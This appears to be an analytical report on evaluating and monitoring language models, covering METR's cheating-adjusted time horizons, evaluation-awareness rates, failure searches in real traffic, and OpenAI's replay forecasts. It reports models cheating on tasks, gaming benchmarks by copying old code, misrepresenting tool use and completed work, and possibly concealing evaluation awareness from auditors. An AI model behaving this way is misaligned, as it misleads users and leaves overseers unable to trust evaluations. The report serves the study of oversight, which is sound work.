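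METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the tasks that determine a long horizon. The invented results below show the effect for a model that attempts ten tasks of each length.

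| Task length | Solved | Cheated | Failed | Success if cheating fails | Success if cheating is discarded | Success if cheating counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30% | 60% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, success falls from 70% at 4 hours to 30% at 16 hours, and passes 50% at 8 hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If the cheating attempts are discarded, success is 60% at 16 hours, and extending the line through the 4-hour and 16-hour results gives an estimate of about 35 hours, but the suite has no tasks of that length. If cheating counts as success, the line between 4 and 16 hours is flat and gives no estimate. METR's calculation is more elaborate but has the same weakness.

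Each treatment also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how much the model does within the rules, and probably understates its ability, because it may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved properly. Counting cheating as success measures its ability to pass by any means. Discarding the attempts with cheating would be fair if the model cheated at random. If it cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the estimate too high. Cheating that METR did not detect raises all three figures.

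METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. According to Transformer, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's usual rule. But comparisons under that rule are reliable only if the models cheat at similar rates, or if METR can assume that they would have failed the tasks on which they cheated.

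In UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat less often than GPT-5.5 (12% of samples versus 15%), according to OpenAI's system card. The card doesn't include sample sizes, and a difference of three percentage points would reach conventional statistical significance only with about 1,000 independent samples per model. Even if the difference is real, it could be consistent with METR's finding, because the two organisations used different tasks. METR warns that the wording of a task and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats, so a claim that one model cheats more than another should name the test.

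METR's report is also not fully independent. OpenAI gave METR access under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that this review would cover only confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions because of the review. It still advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

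### Less awareness, or less of it in writing

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, also compared how often GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier OpenAI models said that they might be in an alignment evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol said this in 16% of samples and a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 in 43%. OpenAI's system card confirms these figures. A checkpoint is a version saved during development, so the rate for the GPT-5.5 that users received may differ.

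The card gives two possible explanations. The model may have been aware of the test less often, or it may have been just as aware and left fewer visible signs. Two quantities determine the measured rate:

stated awareness = share of samples with awareness × share of those in which the model writes it down

Suppose GPT-5.5 was aware of the test in half of the samples and wrote this down in 86% of that half. The fall to 16% could then mean that awareness dropped from 50% to about 19%, or that awareness stayed at 50% and the model wrote it down only 32% of the time. Apollo's two figures are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both. A drop in awareness would make the results of alignment tests more trustworthy. If the model only wrote down its awareness less often, the results would be as doubtful as before, and evaluators would have less evidence of the problem.

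Other measurements in the card do not settle the question. OpenAI had an AI grader search the chain of thought for metagaming, which means reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did this slightly more often than GPT-5.5, although it almost never did so in replayed real conversations. This category is broader than Apollo's because it includes thoughts about a program's tests. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the newer model has generally stopped either thinking about evaluation or writing such thoughts down. METR also observed substantial reasoning about the test environment.

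Deliberate concealment seems unlikely to explain most of the fall. When OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to control features of its own reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words, the model succeeded in 1.3% of cases with about 5,000 tokens of reasoning. That is higher than GPT-5.5's 0.4%, but far smaller than the fall of 27 percentage points. However, a model can leave things out without trying to hide them. In one set of moral questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that the user's suggested answer had influenced it. Its reasoning was also shorter, and much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. Shorter reasoning could have lowered Apollo's figure in the same way, and the card does not report whether Apollo adjusted for length.

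Apollo also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often misidentified the purpose of the tests it detected. In one assessment of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly to hide an ability), it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that makes this mistake may still change its behaviour, but evaluators cannot easily predict how. In a separate test, Apollo gave the model a reason to answer incorrectly, and its accuracy did not fall.

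Comparisons between models also depend on how much of each model's text evaluators can read. Souly and colleagues recorded no remarks about testing from GPT-5, but they could not see its reasoning, and it wrote little text when it used tools. UK AISI later had the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, and advised caution in comparing the three models.

A more direct approach is to ask a model which transcripts come from tests, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. Souly and colleagues both asked this and counted how often models mentioned testing unprompted. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned it about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, in 12.7% of cases compared with 26.5% without extended reasoning, and 17.1% compared with 36.3% with it. Yet when asked to pick out the tests, Opus 4.5 did as well as Sonnet 4.5, and 2 to 3 percentage points better in some comparisons.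 GPT-5.6 Sol may also mention testing less often without being worse at recognising it, but the card reports no results from asking it to identify tests.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview suggested that the model considered this possibility without mentioning it in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts. Researchers can also suppress the internal signals associated with this awareness and see whether behaviour changes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recount that Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases became more likely to misbehave. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar finding for that model, in which some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly in the audits. Good audit scores can therefore depend partly on a model recognising the audit, even when its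 transcripts never mention one.

METR sees the same difficulty with misbehaviour. It found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. To rule this out, a developer would need internal evidence about how it trained and monitored the model, which METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot provide.

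## Searching real conversations for failures nobody has named

Graders count behaviours that someone has already defined, so developers search production traffic for failures that nobody has defined yet. They cannot read millions of conversations, so they need a way to choose which ones to examine.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used the reactions of ChatGPT's users to find unnamed failures. Users tend to show when a model has failed them, sometimes without realising it. The grader, a reasoning model, reads past conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data for improvement. Without being told which faults to expect, it looks for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused this. If so, it writes a diagnosis supported by quotations. Models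 then cluster the diagnoses and summarise the common themes.

In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work in the background. The user waited for hours and grew frustrated. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do the job. The grader inferred the limits of ChatGPT's abilities from these contradictions.

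Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either individual cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. Only that reply made the mistake clear, so a grader shown nothing after the macro would probably have passed it.

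### What a worsening mood can and cannot reveal

Sheahan found that conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. She does not report the violation rate for either group, the number of conversations compared, or how often moods worsened. If moods worsened in 5% of conversations, those conversations would include only about 10% of the ones with violations, and the search would exclude the other 90%. The method can therefore find new kinds of failure, but it cannot show how common they are.

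The clusters also reproduced differences between models that users and release notes had already described. GPT-5's problems involved tone more often than GPT-4o's did, and GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in honesty, correctness and following instructions. This agreement supports the view that the graders respond to real differences, but it is weaker evidence that they can find a fault nobody has noticed.

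Stronger models were better graders when OpenAI compared them on a test set that combined real conversations with deliberate attempts to provoke failures. GPT-5 outperformed the older reasoning model o3, which outperformed o1, both at detecting faults and at matching human experts' severity ratings. Detection improved mainly because the stronger models found more of the real faults.

But even perfect detection of users' moods would miss failures that leave users content. Many users liked the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update, and someone who never checks an invented fact has no reason to complain. Anthropic (2026) reports early results from an Oxford laboratory that studied conversations with Claude. Warmth from Claude was correlated with more positive users, while refusals and disagreement were correlated with pushback. A search for worsening moods would therefore tend to flag justified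 refusals and miss bad advice given warmly.

It can also miss harm to people outside the conversation. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The grader selected the conversation, in what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", because it attributed the distress described in the message to the user.

### Clustering conversations without reading them

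Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) groups conversations by what they have in common, regardless of the user's mood. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Software converts the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the answers have similar meanings. It then groups nearby answers, and another model gives each group a title and a summary. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio matched the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

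To protect users, Clio instructs its models to leave private details out of the summaries, discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and has a model remove any cluster that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that summaries could still leak details from synthetic medical chats, although an outside audit of Anthropic's 2026 data failed to identify any user.

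The minimum cluster size also limits what Clio can find. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear in about 25 of 250,000. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of the minimum, and at that setting Clio would discard the cluster even if it grouped all 25 cases perfectly. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare patterns and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

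What Clio reveals about a model also depends on the question an analyst uses to group conversations. If the question is about the user's task, conversations in which the model falsely claims to have saved a file will be scattered among clusters about essays, budgets and recipes. The abuse that Tamkin and colleagues found was by users, including a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines. If an analyst instead asked what the assistant did wrong, the clusters would be more like Sheahan's.

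In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, on roughly 250,000 conversations each. One of them, METR, was studying how much time coding agents save. Anthropic chose METR's sample from a period spanning a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after. Researchers could use the same design to check whether a cluster of failures grew with the release of a new version.

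The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the conversations. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

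### Searching the transcripts of agents

AI agents use tools to work through long tasks, often without a user whose mood could reveal a problem. One transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, which builds software for studying AI systems. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that looks for actions that are more common in one group of transcripts than in others, for example when each group comes from a different model doing the same tasks. The tool summarises each action without its task-specific details, places similar actions close together on a map, and highlights the areas where one group is overrepresented. A person then reads examples and decides whether anything is wrong.

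Zhong and colleagues used it to find a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project. The old code was still in the project's version history, and MiniMax-M2.5 had been copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks. If so, each of those four solved only two fewer tasks, which could be due to chance.

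A grader might have missed the copying. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar exploit from another benchmark, it described the action as routine and identified the problem only after reading a report of it.

The comparison also saved reviewers time. In three sets of transcripts, the first confirmed case appeared on average at positions 1, 4 and 3 in the tool's suggested reading order, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. But these behaviours were fairly common, with the relevant actions making up 2% of the total in one set. A much rarer behaviour might not form a visible cluster, and one that every model shares would not stand out. Comparing a new version with its predecessor would work well for finding regressions, although harmless changes of style would stand out too.

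With Transluce's tool Docent, a search starts from a question. Its documentation describes turning a loose idea such as "cheating" into detailed instructions that a grader can apply. It also describes asking an AI agent to identify the main reasons for failed runs. The agent can divide the failures into smaller and smaller clusters until each is specific enough for a developer to fix. But a search of only failed runs would have missed the copying in Commit0, because the agents that copied succeeded.

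### From a cluster to a category

A behaviour category needs rules for doubtful cases, as well as the title and examples that a cluster has. The conversation about background work contains two faults, a false promise and false reports of progress. According to *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI was tracking "promising background tasks" and "misrepresenting work completion" separately by June 2026. Neither post says whether the mood search led to these categories.

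The row-deleting macro does not fit neatly into any of the eight misalignment categories on the same list. It is almost the opposite of Confirmation Hacking, because ChatGPT should have asked a question but didn't. If OpenAI trained a model to ask fewer questions, Confirmation Hacking could fall while destructive guesses increased, and the existing counts would show only the fall in Confirmation Hacking.

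After an audit, Williams and colleagues add any important new behaviour to their list, then keep the grader's instructions for each category the same before and after release. A developer that later revises a definition has to regrade the earlier model's saved responses, as it would after changing the judge in an audit.

A missing category can also lead developers to misunderstand a problem that the grader has detected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its grader scored test conversations only on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, whether it used the brand's voice, and how well it personalised its replies. Reviewers confirmed 30 recurring faults. Half were in areas for which the grader had no category, such as keeping track of the customer's cart.

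In 220 test conversations, the grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the cart, and the grader filed 113 of them under brand voice. Anyone reading the category totals would have concluded that the agent had a tone problem. Clustering the notes would have pointed much more directly to the missing category.

The check that decided whether a conversation passed tested only for technical failures and breaches of fixed rules, and did not use the grader's scores. In an earlier batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

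### When false flags outnumber real cases

Once a category exists, the grader's mistakes affect how many cases are counted in it. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other responses that it flags by mistake. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 responses, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would, on average, flag 9 real cases and about 100 other responses.

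| | Responses | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the behaviour | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Do not show it | 99,990 | 100 | 99,890 |
| Total | 100,000 | 109 | 99,891 |

The measured rate is 109 per 100,000, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct. The same grader's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, would be 0.15 on this traffic but 0.95 on a test set in which half the responses showed the behaviour. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5, o3 and o1 can rank graders, but it also used a test set with extra failures, so it does not show how many of their flags would be correct in ordinary use.

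Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If p is the measured rate, f the false-positive rate and s the sensitivity, the corrected rate r is

r = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.00100) / (0.900 − 0.001), which is about 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000. The correction gives the right answer here because the error rates are known exactly, but small mistakes in the assumed false-positive rate have a large effect on the result.

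| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 32 |
| 0.10% | 10 |
| 0.12% | −12 |

In practice, developers estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of responses graded, m₀ the number of labelled responses without the behaviour, and m₁ the number with it. If n is 100,000, m₀ is 10,000 and m₁ is 100, the standard error is about 37 per 100,000, nearly four times the rate being measured. Almost all of it comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate. Uncertainty about sensitivity contributes only about 0.3 per 100,000. To reduce the part due to the false-positive rate to 2.5 per 100,000, people would have to label about two million responses without the behaviour.

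*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is when the grader does little better than guessing. Here the denominator is 0.899, which is large enough, but the correction is still unstable because its numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. The paper also considers prediction-powered inference, which starts from the rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the grader's results on a larger one. That does not help much with a behaviour this rare, because 10,000 labelled responses would contain only about one case.

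False flags also make it harder to compare two versions. If the true rate doubles to 20 per 100,000 and the grader's error rates stay the same, the number of flags rises only from 109 to 118. A study would need about 2.2 million responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this change, compared with 235,000 for a perfect grader. Flags would rise by a similar amount with no change in the behaviour if the new version's style raised the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%.

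Some graders raise far fewer false flags. Even if every flag for calculator hacking in Williams and colleagues' simulated traffic was wrong, the grader's false-positive rate was only 1.7 per 100,000, about sixty times lower than in the example. Calculator hacking leaves a specific trace in the model's tool use, whereas a category such as overconfidence has vaguer boundaries and will probably produce more false flags.

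### Checking flagged and unflagged responses

Reading the flagged responses avoids most of this difficulty. In the example, reviewers would find the nine real cases by reading only 109 responses. They could then put the rate at no less than about 9 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3, without estimating the false-positive rate. If there are too many flagged responses to read, they can check a random sample and scale up the result.

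Reviewers also make mistakes, so it is useful to check their findings again. In the largest review by Zhang and colleagues, the first round produced 147 suspected problems, and a second check, designed to refute them, confirmed 85.

The flagged responses cannot show what the grader missed, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of containing the single missed case. If reviewers find nothing, there could still be up to about 300 missed cases per 100,000 responses under the 3/N rule. If they find the missed case, it represents about 100 responses, and the estimated rate rises from 9 to about 109 per 100,000. To lower the limit on missed cases to 10 per 100,000, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 responses without finding one.

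Reviewers can make better use of their time by sampling doubtful responses more heavily. Suppose a second grader with looser instructions flags another 2,000 responses and reviewers read a random 500 of them. Each real case they find counts as four in the estimated total. Reviewers also need to keep reading a random sample of the remaining responses, because only there can they find cases that both graders missed.

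Clustering can also show where safety classifiers make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's classifiers with a model's ratings of concern, cluster by cluster. The classifiers wrongly flagged help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An overall error rate would have hidden these differences. However, the comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

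This checking requires someone to read conversations, and Anthropic gives employees no access to them in its standard Clio analyses. An analyst who sees a cluster of apparent failures therefore cannot count the false flags in it or look for missed cases elsewhere. The analyst could instead measure the grader's errors on public conversations. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works even if the behaviour is more common or rarer in the public data, as long as the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both datasets. Anthropic's pilot gives reason to doubt this, since some questions that worked for sorting WildChat conversations gave wrong results on Claude's.

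## Forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour by replaying real conversations

A developer can count a behaviour in production traffic only after users have encountered it. Deployment simulation is an attempt to estimate its frequency before release. In a study published by OpenAI in June 2026, Williams and colleagues used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, then checked the forecasts against live conversations. The method predicted the direction of large changes well, but overall its estimates were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. One estimate was too low by a factor of 21.

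### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply in a copy of the product's environment.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
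4. The developer adds any important new kind to its list of categories, fixes the grader's instructions, and measures how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on live conversations with the new model. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close each forecast was.

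Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 to plan a holiday and then asks what it will cost. The replay keeps the user's two messages and GPT-5.2's plan, but GPT-5.4 answers the question about cost. The replay ends there, so it cannot reveal a fault that takes several more turns to develop. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The conversations came from four deployments, all of them "Thinking" models.

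| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

Eleven of the 20 categories cover replies that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or help with violence. The other nine cover conduct such as inventing a tool's results or remarking in the chain of thought about being in an evaluation. The team forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour without seeing its live results, but applied the method to earlier models only in retrospect.

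### Which way the rates moved

OpenAI already had a way to predict whether a new model would misbehave more than the last. It compares how often each model fails on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the forbidden-content categories, so the three updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 give 27 cases in which to compare this method with the replays.

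The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 comparisons. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. The two methods were closer over all 27 comparisons, with the replays correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

The replays' lead comes from five cases in which only they were right. Three concern extremism, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts. The prompts therefore predicted neither a rise nor a fall, which the team scored as a miss. The other two concern help with violent wrongdoing. If both methods were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same one about one time in 16, so the evidence is promising but thin. Both methods also wrongly predicted a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2. It rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

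The team predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing the two models' simulated rates, which helps to cancel errors that affect both. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which suggested almost no change. The live rate rose slightly, from 56.0 to 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's live rate would have wrongly suggested a large fall.

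The choice of comparison also affected how outsiders read GPT-5.5's results. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had it answer recent GPT-5.4 conversations and published the rates in its system card. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw gains in some categories and losses in others, and thought they roughly balanced out if GPT-5.5 was compared with GPT-5.4's replays.

### How close the estimates were

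In its announcement, OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the logarithms of the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91. Some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, so forecasts can achieve a high correlation just by putting them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for the assumption of no change. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

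The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 turns. Assuming no change means using GPT-5.2's live rate as the forecast.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation Hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
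| Calculator Hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of Lying About Tools tripled, almost exactly as the replays predicted. The replays also suggested that the rate of Fabricated Facts would halve, but it rose.

To decide which method was better overall, the team used a score that measures how surprising the live count would be if the forecast were true. If the forecast rate is p and the grader finds K cases in N responses, the score is

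loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss is better. For the same proportional error, the loss is larger for more frequent behaviours. If a forecast is half the true rate, the loss is thirty times as large for a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 responses as for one that occurs 10 times.

Three categories largely determined the result. With losses multiplied by 100,000, the replays' loss was 97 lower than the no-change assumption's for Lying About Tools, but 100 higher for Fabricated Facts and 57 higher for calculator hacking. For the other 17 categories combined, the replays' loss was only 5 higher.

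The team then tested whether the average difference could be due to chance. If neither method is better, the difference in each category is equally likely to be positive or negative. The team therefore recalculated the average for every combination of signs and counted how many favoured the replays at least as strongly as the real data. About 66% did (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the replays were more accurate than assuming no change.

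The replays had a lower loss than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues stress that their estimates were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. These large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody can identify them before release, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the assumption of no change will look bad.

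Selecting categories by their forecasts is fairer, because a developer has those in advance. In eight categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, Fabricated Facts and calculator hacking), the rate rose when it was forecast to fall.

The replays had a lower loss than estimates derived from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but those estimates were a weak baseline. For each category, the team fitted a line to the results of only three earlier models and used it to convert GPT-5.4's failure rate on the prompts into an estimated live rate. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave an estimate of 0.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual live rate was 11.4.

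### When OpenAI made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, categories and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing whichever test makes their results look best. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome. However, these forecasts came too late to inform the launch.

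After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. A programming error had made the estimates from the difficult prompts less accurate. The registered figures also gave GPT-5.2's rate of Fabricated Facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse. Correcting both mistakes weakened the case for the replays.

| Version of the analysis | Categories won against no change | p | Categories won against difficult prompts | p |
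|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, live results unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, live results seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team made the corrections after seeing the live results, so the paper warns readers not to treat the final forecasts' advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. The only forecasts made before release did not significantly outperform either alternative. OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered and does not mention the revision.

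### Calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

In a typical case of calculator hacking, a user might ask for 17.5% of 2,340, and the model would type the calculation into its browser tool and present this step as a web search. The answer may well be right, but the user is misled about where it came from.

The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and according to OpenAI's announcement, its rate was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study, across all models. The team later ran its audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found the behaviour before release.

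The live rate had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 by GPT-5.2, then more than tripled to 35.2 with GPT-5.4. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, low enough to suggest that the problem had almost disappeared.

A forecast can fail because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the copied environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the team waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it answer its own users' conversations in the simulator. The error in the original forecast is the product of two ratios:

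forecast / live rate = (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / live rate)

GPT-5.4 writes the replies in both replays, so the ratio between their rates measures the effect of using different conversations. The ratio between the rate in the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations and the live rate measures the effect of the simulated environment. These two effects can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation is realistic.

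The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. With a perfect environment, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so flaws in the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in sampling software, which they say they have since fixed.

A developer can check the environment before a release by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing the results with its live rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in the GPT-5.6 system card. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

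The same card reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the previous forecast for this behaviour was far too low, so the result has to be confirmed in live traffic. OpenAI could not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts this way because it had changed its simulation too much since making them for a fair comparison with the live rates.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported four statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, while bad responses about mental health fell by about 40%, misrepresentation of completed work by about 30%, and concealed uncertainty by 10%. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for the number of categories. If it tracked about 20 categories, as in the paper, about two false alarms would be expected even if nothing had changed.

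### Changes while the model stays the same

The median category's rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between neighbouring models, so the choice of weeks can reverse a conclusion. For example, a behaviour might occur 20 times per 100,000 turns in a model's first month and 40 times in its last, with an average of 30 over the whole deployment. If the next model starts at 36, it looks 20% worse than the old model's average but 10% better than the old model's last month.

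The team sampled conversations from long periods to cover a wide range of uses, but now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. It cannot tell how much of the variation came from users, because OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments.

Some of the variation must also be chance. If the weekly rates come from the samples listed above, they include only about 14,000 GPT-5 conversations a week. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would then appear once or twice in a typical week, and its weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero with no underlying change.

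For the same reason, small differences between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's rates are weak evidence that the models behave differently. GPT-5.2's rates come from seven weeks in December and January, and GPT-5.4's from two weeks in March. A rise of 10% or 20% could be seasonal, but the tripling of Lying About Tools is much harder to explain that way, particularly since the replays reproduced it using GPT-5.2's conversations.

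### The rarest new behaviour the audit could rule out

The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at or above 2.86 cases per 100,000 responses, or about 1 in 35,000. With up to ten new types, and an audit assumed to notice any type that appears ten times, it divided a 5% risk of missing one between the types. This allows each a 0.5% chance of appearing too rarely:

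P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 responses) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

A type with an expected count of exactly ten does not meet this condition, because chance will often produce fewer.

| True rate | Expected cases | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 70,000 | 10 | 46% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 14 | 11% |
| 1 in 35,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

The audit found no new type, as predicted, but some of the known categories are rarer than this limit. About once in 45,000 turns, GPT-5.4 mentioned being in an evaluation, and the guarantee would not cover an equally rare new behaviour.

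If the audit reliably detected only types that appeared at least 50 times, the same calculation would cover only behaviours that occur in more than about 1 in 10,000 responses. A smaller audit of 200,000 replayed responses before release would have the same limit, even if it detected every type that appeared at least ten times. Measuring rarer behaviours requires other methods.

### Whether a model can recognise a replay

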